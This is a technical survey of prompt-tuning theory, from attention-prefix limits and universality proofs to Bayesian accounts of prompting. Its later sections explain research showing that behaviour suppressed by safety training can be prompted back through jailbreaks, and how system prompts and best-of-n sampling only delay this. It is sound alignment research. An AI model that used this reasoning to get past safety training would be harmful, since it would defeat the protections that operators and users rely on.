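$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_i^\top Hx_j}}{\sum_{r=1}^{T}e^{x_i^\top Hx_r}}.$$

A prefix vector $s$ adds the term $e^{x_i^\top Hs}$ to the denominator and leaves every numerator unchanged. If the prefix receives a share $a_i$ of the attention, the share of each content token $j$ falls from $A_{ij}$ to $(1-a_i)A_{ij}$, so the proportions among the content tokens stay the same.

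If a position gives 0.8 of its attention to one content token and 0.2 to another, a prefix that takes half of the attention reduces these shares to 0.4 and 0.1, and a prefix that takes 90% reduces them to 0.08 and 0.02. The ratio stays 4 to 1. A longer prefix only adds terms to the denominator, so it can't change the ratio either. Fine-tuning can, because it changes $H$ and therefore the numerators.

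The same step gives the head's output. If $t_i$ is the output without a prefix, the output with one is

$$t_i'=a_iW_Vs+(1-a_i)\,t_i.$$

In the earlier example, the prefix vector (5, 0) took a quarter of the attention, so the output was ¼(5, 0) + ¾(0.33, 0.67) = (1.5, 0.5). The prefix always pulls the output towards the point $W_Vs$, and the content affects only how strongly. Petrov and colleagues call this a bias in a constant direction, and they checked it on one head in the first layer of LLaMA. With a prefix in place, the head split its remaining attention across the content in the same proportions as before, and the formula correctly predicted its output.

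The result is about a single head, but a layer usually has several, and a prefix can take a different share of attention from each. It can therefore change the relative weight of two tokens in the layer's output, even though their ratio within each head is unchanged. Suppose one head divides its attention between two tokens 0.8 to 0.2, another divides it 0.2 to 0.8, and both have the same value matrix. The layer adds up their outputs, so the two tokens count equally. If a prefix takes 90% of the second head's attention and almost none of the first's, the totals become 0.82 and 0.28, or about 3 to 1.

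### What small transformers learned from a prefix

To find out what the restriction means in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of ten digits between 0 and 7. One model learned only to sort them in ascending order, and it got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. Other models learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two. Each task came up in a quarter of the training examples, and nothing in the input indicated which one the model should do. The researchers then tried to obtain particular tasks with a prefix:

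| Tasks in training | Model | Target task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | 1 layer, 1 head | Descending sort | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| All four | 1 layer, 4 heads | Any one of the four | 90–98% | high (full fine-tuning) |
| All four | 40 layers, 4 heads | Ascending sort, then add one | 93% | – |
| All four | 40 layers, 4 heads | Double histogram | 1% | – |
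| All four | 4 layers, 4 heads | Double histogram | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

The double histogram replaces each element with the number of times its value occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs few computing resources and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix.

The failure at descending sort seems to follow directly from the fixed ratio. The model's only head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Full fine-tuning reversed that order, but with a prefix the head still concentrated on the zeros. Given the digits 2 6 0 1 4 6 3 0 1 2, the model with the prefix began its reply with 0 0 0 1 3 3, so the prefix broke the ascending sort without producing a descending one.

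The one-layer model with four tasks already had the attention patterns it needed. One head attended to small digits first, another to large digits first, and the other two went through the digits in order. Without a prefix, the model got each task right 22–25% of the time, about what selecting a task at random would give. One prefix vector was enough to select a task. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer prepares all four answers in parallel and that the bias determines which one the MLP uses. In support, they plotted the layer's output at the last input position, where the model has to select a task. The outputs showed no relation to the task until the researchers added the prefixes, which moved the outputs into a separate cluster for each task.

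The 40-layer model had learned both sorting and adding, though it had never seen them combined. The double histogram requires finding equal digits and counting them, which none of the four tasks involves. A transformer with two layers and two heads can solve it exactly, so the task isn't hard. The prefix also didn't fail for lack of adjustable parameters, because a prefix of twelve vectors has exactly as many as LoRA adjusted.

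But the fixed ratio doesn't fully explain this last comparison. Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the MLPs, so the matrix $H$ stayed the same in every layer, and the first layer divided its attention over the content exactly as before. LoRA must have succeeded by changing what the MLPs computed, which changed the vectors passed to later layers. A prefix can change those vectors too, though less freely. The comparison shows that training a prefix can fail where an equally small change to the weights succeeds, but the theorem about attention doesn't prove that every prefix must fail. Petrov and colleagues caution that they studied mostly toy problems and leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

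### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues take a single-layer transformer whose weights meet certain conditions and construct a dataset of two input–output pairs that they prove no soft prompt of any length can make it reproduce. The proof doesn't depend on whether a search for a prompt succeeds. The two inputs share a token, and the limit comes from the outputs required at that token.

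The earlier worked example, with $W_V$ equal to the identity and scores that are powers of 2, shows why this is possible. Let both inputs end in the token (0, 1). Input A begins with (1, 0) and input B with (−1, 0). Without a prompt, the outputs at the last position are $t_A=(0.33, 0.67)$ and $t_B=(-0.33, 0.67)$, and the content scores add up to 3 in both cases. Now add a prompt. The last token is the same in A and B, so it gives each prompt vector the same score in both. Let $Z$ be the sum of these scores and $v$ the average of the prompt's value vectors, weighted by score. The outputs become

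$$\frac{3t_A+Zv}{3+Z}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3t_B+Zv}{3+Z}.$$

The prompt contributes the same vector to both outputs, so their difference is always the original difference multiplied by $3/(3+Z)$, a positive number below 1. For example, with the prompt vector (5, 0), the outputs are (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). A's first coordinate stays larger than B's whatever the prompt contains, so this head cannot perform a task that needs the opposite order. In a full layer, an MLP follows the head, and Wang and colleagues make a further assumption about the MLP to prove their theorem.

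Wang and colleagues also compare prompts with LoRA. To memorise $n$ examples with a single layer, a prompt needs at least a number of parameters proportional to $n$, while for LoRA a number proportional to $n is enough. Both methods may need about the same number, so this doesn't show that LoRA needs fewer. For deeper transformers, they give conditions under which a prompt can at best memorise data from invertible functions, which never assign the same output to two different inputs. This excludes tasks such as sorting texts into categories, where many texts get the same label. But memorising here means reproducing the output vectors exactly. A language model only has to give the right token the highest score, so an approximation can be good enough.

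*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* proves that the number of distinct items a transformer can memorise through a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. Listing input–output pairs one after another achieves linear growth, which is therefore the best possible rate. The paper also proves that the new information a transformer can learn from a prompt has an upper limit, however long the prompt is.

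A fixed limit of this kind can be consistent with universality if the size of the prompt vectors matters, even though approximating every function to any precision takes an unlimited amount of information. In the universality proof, steeper functions need prefix vectors with larger norms. If the norms of the prefix vectors are capped, there is a limit to how quickly a head's output can change as its input changes, and adding vectors does not raise it. If we also count outputs as equal when they differ by less than some small amount, the head can compute only finitely many distinguishable functions of a bounded input, however long the prefix. Petrov acknowledges in his thesis that the transformer results rely on scaling vectors to arbitrary norms, which normalisation hinders in deployed models, and that they do not account for the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

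### A prompt as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* uses probability theory to reach a similar limit. Suppose a network learns to predict sequences from many different tasks without being told which task each sequence comes from. Its predictions are best on average if it acts as a Bayesian predictor, which assigns a probability to every task, updates these probabilities as more of the sequence arrives, and weights each task's prediction by its current probability. A prompt only gives this predictor more evidence about the task.

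The paper's experiments use coin tosses. In training, each sequence came from a coin whose probability of heads was drawn at random between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the ideal predictor gives the next toss a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ of landing heads, known as Laplace's rule.

Suppose we want this predictor to behave like one designed for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. A prompt of three tails produces the right number, 1/5, but a single head afterwards would raise the prediction to 2/6, or 0.33. A prompt with 19 heads in 98 tosses also gives 0.2, and another head raises that only to 0.208. A long enough prompt therefore makes the predictor nearly certain of the coin's bias. This works because a coin with that bias could occur in training.

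Now let half of the sequences come from a coin with probability 0.2 and the other half from one with probability 0.8. The ideal predictor for this mixture starts at 0.5 and works out within a few tosses which coin it is dealing with. No prompt turns Laplace's rule into that predictor, as a calculation for three cases illustrates:

| Tosses seen after the prompt | Ideal for the mixture | No prompt | Prompt with 19 heads in 98 | Prompt with 49 heads in 98 |
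|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 heads in 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

An unbalanced prompt concentrates the predictor's probability on one of the two coins, and a balanced prompt concentrates it on a fair coin. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the probability that the predictor assigns to a coin with heads probability $\tau$ is proportional to $\tau^h(1-\tau)^t$. As a function of $\tau$, this has at most one peak. Matching the mixture requires two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, so no sequence of tosses can do it.

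Real networks only approximate this ideal, and soft prompts give them inputs that no sequence of tosses could. The experiments used a transformer with one attention layer and an LSTM. For the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors, tuned for sequences of 50 tosses, led to optimal predictions over that length. Predictions were only slightly worse up to 200 tosses. The soft prompt did better than the best of the 64 possible hard prompts of the same length. Soft prompts did not lead to optimal predictions for the mixture, but changing the weights could.

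The theory also predicts that prompting will fail on a task that is absent from the training distribution and substantially different from everything in it. A coin whose probability of heads happened not to come up in training isn't substantially different, because the predictor has learned to handle the whole range of probabilities. According to the paper, it is hard to say what would be substantially new to the largest language models, because nobody knows their training distribution explicitly.

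One finding doesn't fit the Bayesian account. Soft prompts made even untrained transformers, with random weights, predict coin tosses well. These networks have no training distribution and no learned skills for a prompt to draw on. The paper's explanation is that freely chosen vectors can push the activations into states that tokens cannot produce. This agrees with Hsu and Lai's theorem that soft prompts can steer almost any randomly weighted one-layer attention network.

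An older experiment had a much weaker result. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes on a randomly initialised GPT-2, an early language model, and barely beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. The difference may be due to the tasks. An ideal predictor for a single known coin outputs the same probability whatever it has seen. Always choosing the most common label is also a constant answer, and a bias is enough to produce either. Labels that vary with the text require weights that extract the right information from it, and random weights may not do that in a form a prefix can use. If the coin tasks need little more than a constant, success on untrained networks is weak evidence that prompts can create complex skills.

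### From a fixed bias to an arbitrary function

In his thesis, Petrov calls himself a "lover of impossibility results" and says that he set out to find a fundamental limit to prompting. He had the fixed-ratio result early on, but he recognised that it didn't prove such a limit. He looked for a pair of functions that would prove one, and when he couldn't find them, he tried to prove the reverse and made quick progress. He started from the idea that attention might act as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new point the label of the closest known one.

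Both results follow from the same formula. With $N$ prefix vectors $s_1,\dots,s_N$, a head's output is

$$t_i'=(1-a_i)\,t_i+a_i\sum_{k=1}^{N}b_k(x_i)\,W_Vs_k$$

where $a_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix as a whole and $b_k(x_i)$ is the fraction of that share that goes to vector $k$. With one vector, the sum is just $W_Vs_1$, the constant bias. With several, it is a mixture, and its proportions depend on the content vector $x_i$.

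In the example with two control points at the poles of a sphere and $\lambda=5$, an input 60° from the north pole gives 99.3% of the prefix's share of attention to the vector with the value +1 and 0.7% to the one with −1. At 120° these proportions are reversed. The bias therefore depends on the input, and the universality proof shows that with enough vectors it can approximate any continuous function. In that construction $a_i$ is close to 1, so the content tokens receive almost no attention, although their proportions relative to each other stay the same.

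Petrov and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that $N$ vectors confine the bias to a subspace of at most $N$ dimensions. This is no restriction once $N$ reaches the width of the head's output. They also noticed that trained prefixes use little of this subspace. They trained a prefix of ten vectors for GPT-2 on a dataset of texts labelled by emotion, and measured how the last input token divided its attention among the ten. In the first layer the division was almost the same for every text, so the ten vectors acted much like one. It varied more in some other layers, and in the third layer the shares of three vectors changed considerably.

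Their explanation is that each vector must both attract attention and set the direction of the bias, and these two roles compete. The triple-width head in the universality proof avoids this conflict, but an ordinary head is not guaranteed to.

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, also found that lengthening the prefix improved performance only up to about 200 vectors for summarising text and about 10 for describing tables in words, after which performance declined slightly. Under the universality theorem, a longer prefix allows greater precision, but only with suitable weights and the best possible choice of vectors, and an ordinary training run may have neither.

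### Which limits survive

The ratio within a head remains fixed, which matters most when the output at one position depends on tokens elsewhere. The proportions $b_k(x_i)$ depend only on the vector at position $i$, so anything the output needs from other content tokens must come through $t_i$, where the head's own weights determine their proportions, or through other layers. This is why there can be two examples that no prompt can make a single layer get right together, even though a single head can approximate any function of one vector. The examples of Wang and colleagues can have the same token at the position where their outputs must differ, so a prefix cannot distinguish them.

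The limit applies within a layer, but the prefix also changes the vectors that the next layer takes as input. Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect for one prefix vector and two attention layers with nothing between them. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ in the second layer gains one term that depends only on $i$, one that depends only on $j$, and a constant, with factors set by how much attention each position gave to the prefix. The term for $j$ can change how much attention one token receives relative to another. For example, if a token receives a quarter as much attention as another, raising its score by $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, relative to the other's gives it twice as much.

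They thought the prefix was still restricted because none of the new terms combines the content of both positions, whereas fine-tuning can produce terms that do. But this restriction holds only if the prefix has a single vector. With several vectors, the biases at $i$ and $j$ depend on the content at those positions, and the second layer multiplies one bias by the other.

For example, suppose that an ascending sorter has one layer before it and one after it, and that prefixes can make both layers replace every digit $d$ with $7-d$. The first layer turns the input 2, 6, 0 into 5, 1, 7. The sorter puts this in ascending order, giving 1, 5, 7, and the last layer turns the result into 6, 2, 0, which is the original input in descending order. The sorter's weights have not changed, and it still attends first to the smallest digits it receives, but these now correspond to the largest digits in the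 original input. The one-layer model in the experiment had no earlier layer that could relabel the digits. A deeper model could be prompted in this way if its outer layers had suitable weights.

The stronger claim of 2023, that a prompt cannot produce completely new behaviour, is therefore false as a statement about all transformers. The opposite generalisation is false too. Petrov and colleagues give the example of a transformer in which an MLP layer has a weight matrix of zeros. If all information has to pass through that layer, nothing about the input survives it, and no prefix can bring it back. (Most transformers have residual connections, which carry information around the MLPs, and the authors themselves consider such weights unlikely.)

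Experiments give some support to the claim that prompts only elicit skills a trained model already has, but the claim's meaning depends on what counts as a new skill. In 2023 Petrov and colleagues predicted that a prompt could not teach a model to translate into a language it had never seen, even with many translated sentences as examples. Petrov's thesis softens this to "likely", but its survey of earlier work cites a result that points the other way. In 2024 Tanzer and colleagues gave large commercial models parts of the only grammar book for Kalamang, a language with few written resources, and the models came close to human performance in translating it. Aycock and colleagues later found that the models had learned from the book's parallel sentences and made little effective use of its grammatical explanations. Translating Kalamang may be a new skill, or it may be an existing skill of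 inferring translations from examples, applied to new material.

Other researchers have shown that transformers can fit a linear model to examples in the prompt, and the same ambiguity arises there. The particular line is new to the transformer, but the procedure for fitting it is in the weights. The claim that prompts can only draw on learned procedures is less informative when those procedures are more general. The attention head in the universality proof only interpolates between control points, and that is enough to approximate every continuous function on its domain.

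## The case that behaviour made rare by training can still be prompted back

Even if prompts can only draw on what a model has already learned, a safety problem remains, because language models learn from text that contains plenty of bad behaviour. Safety fine-tuning makes that behaviour rare. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, if training reduces a behaviour without removing it, some prompt will bring it back, and that this prompt can be short. Their argument treats the model as a probability distribution over texts and the prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, so it doesn't depend on attention or any other part of a transformer.

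### Rarity and the length of a prompt

Suppose that a model's output is a mixture of two components, one that always behaves badly and one that always behaves well. The bad component has a weight of $\alpha$, which is the probability that the model behaves badly without a prompt. By Bayes' theorem, a prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by the ratio between the prompt's probability under the bad component and its probability under the good one. If each sentence of the prompt is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable under the bad component, the odds after $n$ sentences are

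$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{n}.$$

With $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the odds become even after 14 sentences, because $\ln 10^6$ is about 13.8. Another five sentences bring the probability of bad behaviour to 99%. The last column of the table shows what happens if each sentence multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148.

| Weight $\alpha$ of the bad component | Sentences for even odds | Sentences for 99% | Sentences for 99%, at $e^5$ each |
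|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 14 | 19 | 4 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 28 | 33 | 7 |
| $10^{-18}$ | 42 | 47 | 10 |

If the behaviour is made a million times rarer, the prompter needs 14 more sentences, however rare it was before. Wolf and colleagues point out that a cap on prompt length could therefore protect a model in theory, but the cap would have to be tight. For a model that accepts 1,000 sentences, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $10^{-434}$ to keep the odds below even.

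### Behaviour expectation bounds

Wolf and colleagues call their general framework behaviour expectation bounds. It assumes a function $B$ that gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it might produce next, and a prompt can change this average. They write the model's distribution over texts as

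$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $P_-$ is the bad component and $P_+$ the good one. The theorem makes two demands on $P_-$. Its average score must be at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every prompt, so nothing that it reads can make it behave well. It must also be distinguishable from $P_+$, which means that a sentence written by $P_-$ favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ on average. The measure here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

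For instance, suppose sentences are either rude or polite, and that $P_-$ is rude 90% of the time and $P_+$ 10% of the time. A rude sentence multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by 9, and a polite one divides them by 9. The divergence, which is the average gain in log-odds per sentence drawn from $P_-$, is $0.9\ln 9-0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.76. A prompter who uses only rude sentences gains more, $\ln 9$ or about 2.2 per sentence, and so overcomes a weight of $10^{-6}$ with seven sentences.

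The main theorem is that, for any $\epsilon>0$, some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$. With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=10^{-6}$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this gives 18 sentences. The proof starts from text written by $P_-$. On average, $n$ such sentences favour $P_-$ by more than $\beta n$, so at least one text of that length does too. Given a text $s$, the model's score differs from that of $P_-$ by at most $2\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$. This is less than $\epsilon$ once the ratio $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ has fallen to $\alpha\epsilon/4$, and the length in the theorem is enough for that.

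Companies often place a protective prompt before the user's input, with instructions to behave well. In the simple Bayesian example, each sentence of such a prompt might divide the odds of the bad component by $e$, so ten of them would raise the number of sentences needed for 99% from 19 to 29. Wolf and colleagues prove a general version under further assumptions. A protective prompt of $|s_0|$ sentences, drawn from the good component, raises the sufficient length by

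$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s_0|+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}}+1$$

sentences, where $\beta'$ is an upper limit on how strongly a good sentence favours $P_+$, $\sigma$ measures how much this evidence varies, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The protection grows roughly in proportion to the length of the protective prompt, and a long enough adversarial prompt still overcomes it.

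In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies have the same effect as a protective prompt, and the user must write more to outweigh them. Another safeguard is to generate several replies and show the user only the best. With $n$ replies, this adds only $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences to the prompt length in the theorem. If $\beta=1$, choosing the best of 1,000 replies adds about seven sentences.

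### One existing behaviour instead of every function

This claim is narrower than universality because it concerns one behaviour that the model already has. It does not show that a prompt can make a model compute a function that none of its components supports. But it is more worrying because it applies to any model that is a mixture of the required kind, whereas the universality theorems establish only that suitable weights exist. It also concerns prompts made of ordinary text, which every user can send.

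The prompter also needs less knowledge, because the prompt only has to indicate which component should continue the text, whereas in the universality constructions it has to contain the target function. Indicating the component takes about 20 bits of evidence for $\alpha=10^{-6}$ and about 40 bits for $\alpha=10^{-12}$, however much information the component contains.

### Tests on Llama 2

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used substitutes. For the bad component, they took Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned a copy on statements that express an undesirable attitude. The main test concerned the personality trait of agreeableness, and a second concerned opposition to immigration.

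In one experiment, the unmodified chat model represented the good component. For agreeableness, the divergence between the two models stayed between about 20 and 30 per sentence as the text from the bad copy grew longer. At a divergence of 20, each sentence multiplies the odds by almost 500 million. The researchers estimated $\sigma^2$ at 50. With these figures and $\delta=0.1$, a ten-sentence protective prompt would add about 20 sentences to the guaranteed length.

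Another experiment tested whether the chat model itself would start to behave badly. As it read more text from a bad copy, its predictions approached those of the copy, and the initial slope of this change implied that it would switch to bad behaviour after about three sentences. The researchers then generated 32 replies after each sentence of ten such texts and classified the replies by hand. Bad behaviour appeared at about the predicted length, and the default protective prompt delayed it by roughly one sentence. Across both attitudes, they estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30, which puts $\alpha$ between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-13}$. They judged only the first sentence of each reply, so the results don't show whether the bad behaviour would have continued.

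The base model, which had received no safety training, produced bad replies after a single sentence, but its estimated $\beta$ was only about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training both lowers $\alpha$ and raises $\beta$. If so, the rise in $\beta$ could cancel the effect of the fall in $\alpha$. For example, reducing $\alpha$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-10}$ while raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 leaves $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ at 4.6 sentences. However, the two models received differently formatted text, which may account for some of the difference in $\beta$.

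### When a low probability is not a component

The main objection is that a trained model may not be a mixture of this kind. Two toy models illustrate the difference. Both begin a text with a rude sentence one time in a million. Model A's texts are either rude throughout or polite throughout. In model B's texts, every sentence has a one-in-a-million chance of being rude, whatever came before it. A few rude sentences in the prompt are therefore enough to make A continue rudely, but no prompt changes B's chance of being rude.

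Model A gives ten rude sentences in a row a probability of $10^{-6}$, while model B gives them $10^{-60}$. Each further rude sentence reduces B's probability by another factor of a million, so B has no persistently rude component with a fixed positive weight. Wolf and colleagues say their result covers any behaviour that has a finite probability within their framework. But B is rude with a finite probability and is still immune to prompting, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that such a component exists. Safety fine-tuning, if it worked perfectly, would produce something like B.

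They expect models to resemble A because training data come from many sources, some polite and some toxic, and a model that has recognised the source of a text will continue in the same manner. This is plausible for a base model, but fine-tuning may not preserve the mixture. Classifiers they trained on the internal vectors of two LLaMA models also told good statements from bad with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. This result doesn't favour A over B, because a model that refuses consistently must also be able to tell good statements from bad.

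The tests on Llama 2 contain evidence for both. If $P_-$ is a component with weight $\alpha$, the model gives every text at least $\alpha$ times the probability that $P_-$ gives it, so the divergences between $P_-$ and the whole model, added up along a text, can't exceed $\ln(1/\alpha)$. The paper estimates this limit at 30 or less. In the experiment where the chat model represented the good component, the divergence was 20 per sentence, so the total passed the limit at the second sentence. The bad copy used there was therefore not a component of the chat model, or had a far smaller weight than the paper estimates. Wolf and colleagues had deliberately chosen a format in which the chat model would keep behaving well. In another format, the same model began to behave badly after about three sentences. One format that works is enough to prove that a prompt exists, but prompting with bad text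 did not always work.

Distinguishability may also fail, for instance if the good component gradually adapts to what it reads. Wolf and colleagues show that the result still holds if $\beta$ shrinks slowly. If the $i$-th sentence multiplies the odds by only $e^{1/\sqrt{i}}$, a weight of $10^{-6}$ takes about 100 sentences, instead of 19, to reach 99%.

Because the sum of the divergences is limited, their average over $n$ sentences is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$. At some point in a long text, the model's predictions for the next sentence must therefore be almost the same as those of $P_-$, which by assumption is bad. By a standard inequality between divergence and differences in probability, a prompt of at most $2\ln(1/\alpha)/\epsilon^2$ sentences brings the score to within $\epsilon$ of $\gamma$. For $\alpha=10^{-6}$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 2,800 sentences. A persistently bad component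 is thus enough for such a prompt to exist, though distinguishability affects how long the prompt must be.

### Whether training can bring the weight to zero

The theorem does not apply if $\alpha$ is exactly zero. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of safety fine-tuning, would not make $\alpha$ zero even if it worked perfectly. The method rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving away from the version it started with. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. Because the exponential is always positive, a harmful answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards.

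If harmful answers earn a reward lower by 1 than safe ones, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, training divides the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If each sentence of a prompt multiplies these odds by $e$, ten more sentences offset the training. This holds only if the prompt can keep raising the odds in the original model, as it can when that model has a component that always gives harmful answers. As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose comparing the tuned model's answer to a harmful request with the original model's answer to a safer version of that request. In their tests, this lowered the average success rate of harmful requests from 42% to 37% on one benchmark and from 28% to 21% on another.

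Su and colleagues also prove a theorem of their own about jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a safety-trained model do what its training should prevent. It doesn't assume a mixture or a long prompt. For a harmful topic, they list the $n$ answers that the model might give and call the model unsafe if the harmful answers together have a probability of at least $p$. They assume that an attacker can shift the answer probabilities by a distance $\epsilon$ towards the unsafe region by rewording the request. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

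$$1-\gamma_s\,(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $a_\epsilon$ grows with the number of harmful answers and with $\epsilon$. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the safest region, compared with models whose answer probabilities are random.

Suppose 121 of 1,001 answers are harmful, $p$ is 10% and the attacker does no rewording. If we treat the paper's approximate formula for $a_\epsilon$ as exact, $a_\epsilon$ is about 2.1 and the bound is 98% when $\gamma_s=1$. The bound falls to zero by $\gamma_s=57$. Since safety training aims to make $\gamma_s$ large, the theorem guarantees least when that training succeeds. It also assumes that rewording can move the model towards harmful answers, which is much of what is in dispute.

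A later paper, *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026), calls earlier analyses of refusals and jailbreaks "largely phenomenological" and looks for the cause in the models' structure. It derives a trade-off between safety and usefulness that holds under certain conditions.

### Training as a change in prior probability

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) partly tests the mixture view. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. The paper treats the model as the same kind of Bayesian predictor as in the coin-toss experiments. The prior, which is the probability the model gives a task before any examples, corresponds to $\alpha$, and the strength of each update corresponds to $\beta$. If safety training lowers only the prior, enough examples should restore the behaviour in full.

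They trained small transformers on artificial text from five random processes and then trained them further on one of the five. A small amount of this further training changed the priors strongly but had little effect on what the models had learned about each process. Larger models needed more of it to suppress the other four processes. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, also changed what the models had learned about the processes, and the Bayesian formula fitted less well. Some forms of training may therefore do more than lower $\alpha$.

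They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta trained to follow instructions. This training had lowered the estimated prior of unsafe behaviour, but the estimated probability of the unsafe task still rose as examples accumulated, until it levelled off near its maximum. In a model like B, it would not have risen.

The evidence for a Bayesian mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself. Across seven instruction-trained models, the Bayesian formula had an average normalised error of 0.163, while three formulas without a Bayesian basis had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. The Bayesian formula was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but the researchers tested this on artificial text. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, and they cite research that attributes in-context learning to something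 like gradient descent, or to different algorithms depending on the task and model size.

### From existence to a prompt someone can find

The proof by Wolf and colleagues takes its prompt from the bad component, which nobody can access in a real model. They report that an approximation was enough in their tests. They also prove that, under an added assumption about how much the evidence varies, most sufficiently long texts from the bad component work as prompts. With their estimates for agreeableness and $\ln(1/\alpha)=30$, a text of just over five sentences brings the score to within 0.1 of $\gamma$ with at least 90% probability. If the assumptions hold, someone with a good imitation of the bad component needs little searching to find a prompt that works.

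The NP-completeness result of Yu and colleagues doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns the worst case. But Wolf and colleagues made their imitation by fine-tuning, which requires a copy of the weights. Users of a closed service don't have one, so they have to write prompts by trial and error. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models how success grows with repeated attempts and finds that the growth follows no fixed power law, though its experiments cover only medium-sized models with public weights.

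## Whether trained models have the attention and value matrices that the proofs need

The previous argument concerned behaviour that a model has already learned. The larger claim, that a prompt could make a deployed model compute any function, depends on the model's weights. A sceptic can accept the universality theorem and still say that no model trained on text has the hand-built attention and value matrices that the proof uses. The best reply so far is that a head with random matrices also works, at least in a very small network.

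### What the constructed head has and a trained head may lack

The head that Petrov and colleagues constructed almost ignores the content tokens and needs separate blocks of coordinates for the content, the locations and the values. Training on text does little to encourage these features. Heads move information between tokens, so one that ignores the content is usually useless, and training doesn't reserve coordinates for a prefix that the model has never seen. The exact entries of the matrices matter less, because multiplying the blocks by invertible matrices gives an equivalent head in other coordinates, but the head still needs separate blocks in some coordinate system.

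Petrov and colleagues consider their construction for whole sequences highly unlikely to arise in training. It needs 1,002 layers for a thousand-token input, while LLaMA-7B has 32. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B has 126, enough for 124 tokens. The three-layer version in Petrov's thesis avoids this depth, but it needs either a thousand heads in its last layer or a much steeper function.

Heads in real models are also narrower than their input vectors. Each head in LLaMA-7B projects vectors of 4,096 coordinates down to 128 dimensions before comparing them, so its matrix $H$ has a rank of at most 128. If two content vectors differ only in directions that this projection discards, every prefix vector gets the same score from both. The prefix can therefore make the head compute only functions of a 128-dimensional summary of its input. This may be a mild restriction in the first layer, where the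 input is one of 32,000 token embeddings, which 128 dimensions can easily keep apart.

### What the proofs leave out

The proofs allow unlimited precision and vectors of any length. Petrov adds in his thesis that they leave out residual connections, normalisation layers, position encodings and the various activation functions of real models. Some of these are easier to add to the proofs than others.

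A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a head that should compute $f(x)$ produces $x+f(x)$. The prefix can correct this by storing $f(p)-p$ instead of $f(p)$ at each control point $p$. The function $f(x)-x$ is continuous whenever $f$ is, so the single-head theorem covers it.

Normalisation is a more serious obstacle. The length of the prefix vectors sets the sharpness $\lambda$, which grows as $\epsilon^{-4}$, so halving the error $\epsilon$ can require vectors 16 times as long. If a model rescales every vector to a standard length before the attention block, a soft prompt can't use length to control sharpness, and the fixed weights determine how sharp the head can get. Prefix-tuning can avoid the problem by supplying keys and values directly, after the normalisation.

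The sequence construction relies on each token's absolute position, but many models encode only the distance between tokens. In their survey, Abbasi and Hooshmand describe a proof by Luo and colleagues that transformers with such relative position encodings cannot approximate certain continuous functions of sequences, no matter how their weights are set. Luo and colleagues also propose a modified architecture that can.

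### Steering a network with random weights

Hsu and Lai (August 2026) replace the constructed matrices with random ones. Their network has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP. It takes one content vector $x$, adds a coordinate fixed at 1 and then zeros to fill the full width, and returns one number. A soft prompt of $n$ vectors makes this network approximate the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, the weighted average of known values that the universality proof also uses.

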